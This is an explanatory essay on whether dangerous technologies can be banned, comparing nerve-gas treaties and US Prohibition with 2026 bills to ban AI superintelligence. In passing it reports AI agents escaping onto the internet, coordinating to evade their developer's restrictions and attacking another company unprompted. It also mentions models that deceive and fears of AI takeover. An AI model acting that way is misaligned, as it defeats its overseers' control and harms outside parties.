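# Whether Dangerous Technologies Can Be Banned: Nerve Gas, Alcohol Prohibition and AI

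## What a precautionary ban is and what it would mean for one to work

A ban on a technology is a law or treaty that forbids people to make it, sell it, use it or, in the broadest cases, work out how to build it. Governments have banned poison gas, alcoholic drink, asbestos and human cloning, with very different results. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want the ban in place before anyone builds it. A common objection is that bans on technology do not work.

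Both sides tend to cite the same two historical cases. The usual example of a successful ban is the one on nerve agents (commonly called "nerve gas"), which are chemical weapons such as sarin and VX that disable the nervous system. Almost every state has renounced them by treaty, although nobody doubts that they kill. The usual example of a failed ban is Prohibition in the United States, which banned alcohol nationally under a constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

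Both cases look like hard tests with clear results, since governments gave up a weapon, which they rarely do, and a rich state with courts and police could not stop its citizens from drinking. The two cases differ in nearly everything else. Only a small number of armies are customers for nerve gas, while millions of ordinary people bought alcohol because they liked it. Anyone who reasons from either case to AI has to show that AI resembles it in whatever respect made the ban hold or collapse.

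Whether a ban on AI would work is a separate question from whether AI is dangerous enough to deserve one. Someone can believe that superintelligence would be a catastrophe and still expect a ban to fail, or think the danger is exaggerated and accept that governments could stop the work if they chose.

### Bans, moratoria and licences

A precautionary ban is one that a government imposes because a technology might do grave harm, before anyone has proved or suffered that harm. People often confuse it with moratoriums, licensing, and bans that follow proven harm.

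A moratorium is a ban that its makers intend to end, either at a set date or once stated conditions hold. AI policy has seen proposals of both kinds. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. A later statement, whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on superintelligence "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) reproduces both appeals. The second proposal is also a moratorium, despite the word "prohibition", because it has an exit condition. How long such a ban lasts depends on the condition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March,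 would halt the construction of new data centres until legislation to protect the public from AI becomes law, which is fairly easy to verify. Scientific consensus is much harder to recognise, and if people cannot agree that it exists, the moratorium becomes a permanent ban in practice.

Licensing leaves a technology lawful for those who obtain permission. A company may develop a medicine, for example, but it needs a regulator's approval before selling it. A ban after proven harm rests on different evidence from a precautionary ban. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to ban most asbestos products in 1989, doctors had been treating asbestos disease for decades, and the argument was about how many cases the rule would prevent and how much it would cost. Supporters of a precautionary ban have no such record, so they have to argue from how the technology works, from expert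 opinion and from analogy.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill combines a precautionary ban, a moratorium and a licensing scheme. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently, pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An argument against one of these measures may not apply to the others. A later Congress could also repeal the permanent ban.

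### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

The usual justification for acting before harm is proven is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law. Its weak and strong forms have very different requirements.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard weak form of the precautionary principle. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. A government may still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

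Strong forms of the principle were in circulation by the mid-1990s, and a widely publicised one dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, includes their statement in its account, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They dropped Rio's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, such as a company, whereas under Rio a regulator who wants to intervene must still make a case, if only on incomplete evidence.

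Neither text demands bans. The Wingspread group asked for "measures" and for an examination of every alternative, including no action. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) lists four variants of the principle from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. The mildest holds only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. Two others call for a margin of safety or for the best available technology. The "prohibitory" variant, which is closest to a precautionary ban, would require authorities to forbid any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

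Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, accepts the weak form and regards it as close to a truism. He objects that the strong form gives no guidance. Banning a technology also carries risks, so a rule against taking uncertain risks would forbid both the technology and the ban.

He describes two ways this happens. A restriction can deprive people of benefits, as with the "drug lag", in which strict testing protects some patients from bad medicines but leaves others without good ones. It can also push people towards a substitute, as when a country that gives up nuclear power burns more coal. When the American government considered cutting the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, the head of the EPA worried that the expense would close local water systems and send households to private wells, in regions where natural arsenic could exceed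 700 parts per billion.

Sunstein takes the appeal of precaution seriously. Most people would choose a certain loss of $20 over a one per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average (0.01 × $1,980 = $19.80). People buy insurance for the same reason, and a ban can look like insurance against an unlikely catastrophe. The comparison fails if the ban brings its own small chance of a large loss, because a dislike of catastrophe then no longer favours either choice. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they feel losses more than forgone gains, trust nature more than new inventions, and look at one hazard at a time.

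Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, answers that the strong principle neither requires eliminating all risk nor ignores trade-offs. By shifting the burden of proof, it makes firms investigate the hazards of their products before anyone gets hurt. That seems a fair defence of the principle as a basis for licensing, where a developer with good evidence can win approval. It is a weaker defence of an outright ban, because under a ban no evidence from the developer can win approval.

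Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, applies Sunstein's argument to AI and lists help with vaccine development and the modelling of protein folding among the benefits that society might forgo. Advocates of a superintelligence ban reply that their target is narrow. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, separates superintelligence from AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and the economy. A narrow ban gives up less, but it still forgoes whatever good a safe superintelligence might have done, and the pause that accompanies the ban in the American bill could delay other benefits.

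### The stage at which a ban acts

Bans also differ in where they cut into the life of a technology, which runs from research through manufacture and sale to use.

| Ban | What it forbids | What it leaves lawful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Using poison gas in war | Making and stockpiling it |
| Volstead Act (1919), the law that enforced American Prohibition | Making, transporting and selling alcoholic drink | Drinking it |
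| Chemical Weapons Convention (signed 1993) | Every step from development to use | Toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and other peaceful purposes |
| Proposed superintelligence bans (2026) | Research and development leading towards a system that does not yet exist | Other AI, subject to whatever rules apply |

A ban on use alone requires little of the parties in peacetime, but it lets them keep their stockpiles, so a government that changes its mind can use the weapon the same day. The Volstead Act restricted the supply of alcohol but left demand unchanged.

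A ban faces two difficulties that grow as it reaches further back towards research. The first is dual use. The same chemical or computer may have both harmful and legitimate purposes, so banning the harmful ones threatens the legitimate ones. The second is verification, the inspections, declarations and measurements by which parties check that everyone else is obeying. Research is harder to verify than use because a research programme may leave very little for an outsider to see, while a gas attack leaves casualties.

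Proposals to ban superintelligence would intervene at an earlier stage than any of the historical bans in the table, because superintelligence does not exist. The American bill covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing it (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). Casar says the bill also bans "AI building AI" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026), which researchers call recursive self-improvement and which is a possible route to superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, named the general idea relinquishment, meaning deliberately giving up the development of a technology or a line of research.

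The case for acting this early depends on whether superintelligent systems would escape human control. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay in Persuasion, presents them as agents that would pursue their own objectives, unlike nuclear weapons, which remain tools. If that is right, a ban on use comes too late, since the harm can begin once the system exists. Rules on use could be enough if the systems would stay under their owners' control, and would intrude far less on research.

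### Four tests of whether a ban works

"Bans don't work" can mean several things, and people who disagree about a precedent are often measuring different ones. Four tests keep them apart.

Compliance is how far people obey the ban. Delay is how much later a technology arrives or spreads under the ban than it would have otherwise. Nobody observes when it would have arrived or spread without the ban, so any figure for delay is an estimate. Net harm is the harm the ban prevents minus the harm it causes, including the lost benefits and dangerous substitutes that Sunstein describes. Durability is how long the ban lasts.

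A ban can pass one of these and fail another. Suppose a country outlaws nuclear power and replaces its reactors with coal-fired plants. Compliance would be nearly perfect, since nobody can hide a nuclear power station, and the law might last for generations. But if the coal smoke kills more people than the reactors would have, the ban has failed on net harm, which counting violations would not show.

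How much each test matters also depends on what people fear. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks that merely slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction, so for him a ban's value depends almost entirely on whether it lasts. A six-month pause can offer only delay, and its value depends on what people do with that time.

How much compliance a ban needs also depends on how the harm occurs. When harm accumulates gradually, as it does with drinking, partial compliance can reduce it. But if a single violator could do all the damage, as Miotti believes of superintelligence, 99 per cent compliance may do little more than delay it.

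### How precautionary the two precedents were

Neither gas nor alcohol gives a clean test of a precautionary ban, because both had done visible harm before they were banned. Gas had killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War before governments signed the Geneva Protocol. American temperance campaigners had spent most of a century pointing to drunkenness, domestic violence and ruined health before they won a national law.

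Nerve agents are a partial exception. German chemists discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936, eleven years after the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol's wording was broad enough to cover gases that nobody had made yet, so in that sense governments had banned the use of nerve gas in advance. But they were generalising from chlorine and mustard gas, which their own armies had used and been attacked with.

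Campaigners against superintelligence are trying something similar with thinner evidence. No one has built superintelligence, so it has hurt no one, and campaigners argue from how weaker systems have behaved. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of a US bill by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an episode that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions. Such incidents show that developers can lose control of current systems, but the two sides dispute how much they reveal about a far more capable one. Governments have not yet treated them as enough to justify a ban. More than 70 British MPs and peers backed a superintelligence bill from the MP Alex Sobel, but the government said a ban was not the right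 approach, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The Los Angeles Times judged that the American bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress.

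## The case that dangerous technologies can be banned

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in Wired magazine, made the best-known argument for giving up whole lines of research before they do harm. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had spent 25 years building software and microprocessors, and he insisted that he was no Luddite. He based his argument on weapons that governments had already renounced, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence still cite similar cases.

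### Joy's argument for relinquishment

Joy feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics, including machines more intelligent than people. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. All three could produce things that copy themselves, so an engineered plague, unlike a bomb, could go on spreading after a single accident. Nuclear bombs took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to be large. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe.

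Joy considered whether people could defend themselves instead. One of his examples was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that a local system might let through only a few per cent of the missiles but that a shield over the whole country was nonsense. Joy did not explain why leaks would matter more with things that replicate, but the reason is that an organism that gets through can make more of itself, while a missile does a fixed amount of damage.

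Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere to defend against runaway replicators. Joy replied that this system might attack the biosphere itself, as a disordered immune system attacks the body. He concluded that nobody could build such shields in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as having no shield. His case for giving anything up depends on this conclusion, because a workable defence would make that unnecessary, but he offers little evidence for it beyond his examples.

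That left relinquishment, which for Joy meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" as well as what people build. He never says exactly which kinds. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, so he did not want to abandon genetic engineering altogether. His main worry in that field was an engineered plague, and his main worry across all three fields was self-replication. He hoped people would first agree on the future they wanted and then work out what to give up.

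Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. He attributes it to self-interest. Creating the weapons would take an enormous effort, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the United States was "more secure if we did not pursue them". Governments then wrote the renunciation into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993. Joy hoped that they would build on these successes and make a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies, with nuclear weapons next.

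This is a good argument when a technology is hard to develop but easy to copy, because it gives a government a reason to stop even if it distrusts its rivals. It gives less reason to expect the rivals to stop too. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme. The United States could do without biological weapons because it still had nuclear ones. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would give up much more by stopping.

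Joy expected the new technologies to be harder to police because forbidden work would be harder to tell apart from legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify, since its military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity, but genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were commercial from the start. Joy therefore wanted inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites. The Biological Weapons Convention was an awkward model for this, because it has no inspectorate. Joy expected strong resistance to inspections from people who valued their privacy and companies with secrets to protect. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if doing so seriously harmed them personally.

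### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a ban is feasible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, have a narrower target than Joy. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international treaty to stop its development. They defend the feasibility of a ban in the book's online supplement, mainly in the entries *Can a technology really be stopped?* and *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*

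Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments obstruct technology all the time. American companies cannot enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. The United States also regulates drugs, medical devices, housing, broadcasting, childcare and pest control, and every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this is excessive. They believe the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, kills far more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They conclude that "humanity absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress", and that it would be absurd to use this ability on medicine and housing but not on something that would kill everyone.

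This comes from people who dislike most regulation, which makes it an effective reply to the flat claim that nobody can stop technology. But most of the examples are licences, which leave the activity lawful, and all of them operate inside one country. No authority can regulate every AI laboratory in the world the way a state board can regulate every hairdresser in the state. When American rules made nuclear power expensive, other countries kept building reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention chemical weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons technology, which are much closer to the case they need because governments had to restrain one another.

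They use the same history to answer people who fear that a ban would make governments too powerful. They argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The treaty they want would also forbid governments from building superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a ban could be narrow. Most people do not own dozens of top-of-the-line AI chips or run huge data centres, so they would hardly notice. Existing chatbots and self-driving cars could stay. "It's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often," they write. They would also make exceptions for medical AI, provided that it had adequate oversight and did not become dangerously general. How much could continue would depend on whether inspectors could distinguish a data centre serving an old chatbot from one developing a more capable system.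 If they could not, a safe ban would have to shut down more.

Yudkowsky and Soares think enforcement is practical because developing the most advanced AI now takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and huge amounts of electricity. This makes it more like enriching uranium than like the small-group threat Joy described. They also suggest building emergency off switches into AI chips, though they admit that this would not solve the problem, since there may be no warning before a disaster.

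They do not expect the physical bottleneck to last by itself. They write that if chips and algorithms keep improving, meaningful AI development may be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years, so they propose stopping that progress as well. This makes the ban broader than the promise about chatbots suggests. It would have to restrict some research on algorithms, which needs far less equipment than training a large model, and perhaps improvements in chips that people want for other reasons. The argument that a ban would be easy to enforce therefore gets weaker each year that governments wait.

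Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that, in their experience, people who believe humanity cannot stop the race are "simply failing to understand the point" that superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it. Nobody could benefit from such a system, so there would be no reason to race to build it. They concede that people feared nuclear power because they associated it with destroyed cities, whereas people associate AI with helpful chatbots. They see this lack of understanding as the main obstacle to a ban.

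Not all of these claims depend on how dangerous superintelligence is. Someone who thinks it harmless can accept the historical claim that governments have restricted many technologies. Whether a ban could spare existing chatbots and whether frontier development needs huge data centres are engineering questions, and their answers don't depend on the danger either. But the danger does affect what a ban would sacrifice. If superintelligence could be safe, giving it up might mean losing cures and wealth on a scale that Yudkowsky and Soares do not account for.

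Political will depends on whether people believe a technology is dangerous, so governments could ignore a real danger or ban something harmless out of fear. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that governments would act if they too believed AI was dangerous, but the regulation of hairdressers is weak evidence for that.

### Calls for a prohibition

The largest public appeal for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released in October 2025. The signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Signatures passed 50,000 soon after the launch, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, and later reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

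The signatories come from an unusually wide political range. They include five Nobel laureates, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. This is evidence of support for the idea beyond the usual circle of AI researchers, though signing a short statement is easy for a public figure and does not commit anyone to a method of enforcement.

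The signatories do not all describe the statement in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, as Castanet reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The proposal differs from the licensing requirement that his description suggests. A company can win a licence by proving its own case to a regulator, but under the statement it would have to wait for scientists in general to agree and for the public to accept the technology.

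Others have since repeated the demand. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 calls for a halt to the race for superintelligence on the same two conditions, as well as off switches and criminal penalties for some executives, as The News reported in *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, appeals to earlier international agreements on contentious issues and argues that even the leading military powers have no interest in losing control of their own systems. He also notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Hunt sees no sign that companies will arrange a pause themselves, so he wants governments to do it.

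The bills of September 2026 would turn the demand into law. Sobel's British bill would impose a ban at home and require the government to push for an international one. ControlAI has shown a separate draft bill to Republican and Democratic congressional offices. Miotti wants the United States to begin with bilateral agreements and to work with its allies to deter anyone else from developing superintelligence. He sees China as a reason for an international ban, because a superintelligence built there would threaten everyone, including the Chinese.

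### Calls for a slower pace

Many people inside the AI companies want something weaker than a ban. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that gathered more than 1,300 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

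The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, stressed this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on his blog thezvi, and thought it helped explain why so many people could sign. Someone could want a way to slow down without believing it was time to use it. In September the legislators behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

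The employees also wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for a deliberate slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute most of the difficulty to a failure to understand the danger, but the employees know the work well and think that some of the tools are missing too. Governments might still manage a crude ban without these tools, for instance by closing large data centres, but a narrow ban that leaves harmless AI alone needs them.

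By September, Amodei wanted a slowdown as well as the means to achieve one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when an open letter proposed one, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now learn from them. He thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

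He changed his mind for two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He stated that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

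In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first bears on whether a ban would work, since it assumes those states would continue development. The other two are reasons not to want a ban. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

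Yudkowsky and Soares could take this as partial support. Amodei takes the danger seriously and still calls a ban infeasible, but he rates the danger much lower than they do. The worry about who builds AI first also matters less if nobody could control the result. Even so, a government that fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's view would have to decide whether its rivals did too, because a rival that did not could keep the race going.

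Amodei proposes legislation instead of a ban, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help train later ones, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Casar and Sanders replied that the country still needed a ban. Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not "just ease up on the gas pedal", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thought the waiting periods were too short and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

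Pacing AI development depends on someone being able to examine a model and decide whether it is safe to continue. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably do this, so companies might continue dangerous work with official approval. A ban on frontier development would avoid some of these case-by-case judgements, although officials would still have to decide what counted as frontier development.

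Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, liked Amodei's essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what was in it. The only federal bill Anthropic had backed was a draft from October. The draft would let the government block a model's release if it imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). This is far narrower than a precautionary ban, because officials would have to show that a catastrophe was close.

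The politics of all these proposals changed in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, can still veto whatever they pass.

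## The case that bans fail or only delay

Many people would expect a ban on superintelligence to fail even if it became US law. Some think industrial societies will never hold back a useful invention for long. Others fear that a ban would leave the work to criminals, or that a single violation would undo it. Still others argue from history that bans on technology only ever delay it. These arguments all predate the current debate about AI, and several of the people who made them took the dangers of technology as seriously as Joy did.

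### Von Neumann and the ethos of the industrial age

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on nuclear weapons and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) for Fortune magazine. He argued that technology had outgrown political geography, because nuclear weapons, and perhaps one day control of the climate, could affect the whole earth while each government ruled only part of it. He called banning the most dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution".

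Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Officials who tried to keep secret military science apart from open science had managed it for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within a decade. He also argued that harmful techniques have military value, so whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over those who obey it. A ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement. But he thought an authority able to enforce it could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems, and then the ban would hardly be necessary.

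John von Neumann thought the most important reason was cultural. He wrote that prohibiting invention is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age". He could imagine it only after the feared disasters had happened and people had lost all faith in technological civilisation. He took industry's quick recovery in the places most damaged by the world wars as evidence that even those wars had not destroyed that faith. He would have preferred to abolish war. Failing that, he put his hopes in a long series of small, correct decisions.

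The cultural argument is a prediction, and governments have since done some of what von Neumann found hard to imagine. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid development as well as use. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* lists other bans that came before any disaster. A 1977 convention prohibits large-scale modification of the weather in war. A 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people, and the Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868 that states had banned a weapon of military interest before its use in battle. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

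However, countries gave up little by accepting these bans. Sandberg thinks the cloning ban has held because hardly anyone wants to clone people, and nobody has yet made weather modification useful to an army. The laser and weather agreements also restrict only use, whereas von Neumann wrote about "invention and development". Industrial societies will evidently forbid some technologies in advance, at least when they don't much want them, but none of these cases shows that they would give up something as profitable as AI.

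The evidence for von Neumann's argument about lions and lambs is also mixed. Since 1952 an American law has allowed the government to keep patents secret if publishing them would harm national security. According to Sandberg, secrecy orders under this law seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain and reduced later work on them even after officials lifted the orders. This suggests a government can hold back a line of research longer than von Neumann thought, though secrecy does not stop the government from using the invention.

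Critics of the Sanders–Casar bill make the same complaint about AI. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Better drafting might fix that, but von Neumann thought no line between the useful and the harmful would last, however carefully drawn.

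### Kurzweil and More on driving the work underground

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to the dangers of self-replicating technology and often defended him against people who thought such things impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning broad areas of technology would "only push these technologies underground", where development would continue without ethics or regulation, and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

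He also doubted that anyone could give up a field like nanotechnology. Many separate industries are trying to make things smaller, each for its own reasons, and all of that work leads to nanotechnology. Stopping would be "economic suicide" for a company or a country.

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that global relinquishment had practically no chance of success, because six billion people would never agree to give up such large medical, economic and military benefits. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to develop the technology faster so that they would have the knowledge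 to defend themselves. As evidence that bans fail, he noted that governments had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

Kurzweil predicts that the wrong people will carry on despite a ban, and that they will do so "unimpeded". The history of recreational drugs supports only the first claim. After decades of enforcement, production and use are still widespread, much as illegal markets supplied drinkers during Prohibition. Traffickers have even innovated, for example by finding a new way to make fentanyl. Sandberg notes that the bans also drastically reduced scientific research into the same drugs, which matches Kurzweil's fear that scientists would obey a ban and criminals would not.

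A ban that some people evade could still slow work at the frontier. Most researchers work openly, for institutions that obey the law, and they depend on funding and reputation. Sandberg concludes that research and commercial development are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves. Nobody knows how to build superintelligence, so an underground group could not follow a published recipe, as an illegal drug laboratory can. It would have to discover the method without the money, equipment and colleagues that the leading companies have. A technology is much harder to contain once it exists as computer code, as the American government found when it tried to restrict the export of cryptography in the 1990s.

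More's nuclear example is weaker than it looks. Eight decades after the first nuclear weapon was built, nine states have them, though many others have the industry to build them. Governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict access to materials, processes and key components, and they put political pressure on states that tried to get round the restrictions. More counts these controls as a failure because some states got the bomb anyway, but they have been a considerable success at delaying its spread.

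His argument about disarming the responsible depends on whether having a dangerous technology helps to defend against it. It often does, as when a laboratory that understands engineered viruses is better able to design a vaccine. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a responsible company that builds one adds to the danger. Historical cases cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on how superintelligent systems would behave.

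More also warned that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia", though he left his reasons for a separate article. How much coercion a ban needs depends on what inspectors have to find. Stopping all molecular engineering might mean watching every small laboratory in the world, which would be oppressive. Watching a limited number of very large data centres would be less oppressive. Kurzweil opposed broad bans, but one of the protections he wanted instead was "computer-assisted surveillance by law enforcement", so rejecting a ban does not necessarily avoid surveillance.

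The claim about economic suicide applies mainly to a company or country that stops alone. A ban that also binds competitors removes much of the disadvantage, although everyone still loses the benefits. Stopping alone for a short time also seems survivable, though it is a much smaller step than giving up the technology. Anthropic's chief executive said in an announcement reproduced by Common Dreams that the company has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

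### Kurzweil's narrow relinquishment

People who quote Kurzweil against bans tend to leave out that he accepted some and was concerned with how broad they should be. He thought "relinquishment at the right level", which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, was part of a responsible answer to the dangers. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation founded by Drexler, that engineers should not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicating machines that carry their own instructions for replication. Under a design called the "broadcast architecture", replicating machines would instead have to get those instructions from a secure central server, so cutting them off from it would stop them multiplying.

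More liked these ideas as voluntary safeguards but saw that less cautious people would ignore them. This is a problem for Kurzweil, because a narrow ban can drive work underground as a broad one can. The best reply is probably that a narrow ban leaves most of the benefits lawful. A company can sell medical nanomachines without making any that survive in the wild, so it gains little by cheating.

A ban on superintelligence is less clearly narrow in this way. It would spare most existing uses of AI, which is why campaigners such as Miotti call it narrow. But several leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, and the ban would forbid the part of AI that is most valuable to them, so they would still be tempted to cheat.

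Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology without abandoning it. By his estimate, antivirus software and similar defences had kept the damage to less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this strengthened his case, because people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. He may be right, but people would then presumably enforce a ban on a lethal technology more vigorously too.

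### Merkle and the single violator

Ralph Merkle, who designed the broadcast architecture, said in a June 2000 interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". He reasoned that if 99.99 per cent of people comply, the remaining 0.01 per cent will be the ones who develop the technology. The Foresight Institute, which he advised, published the passage in *Merkle to ACM*.

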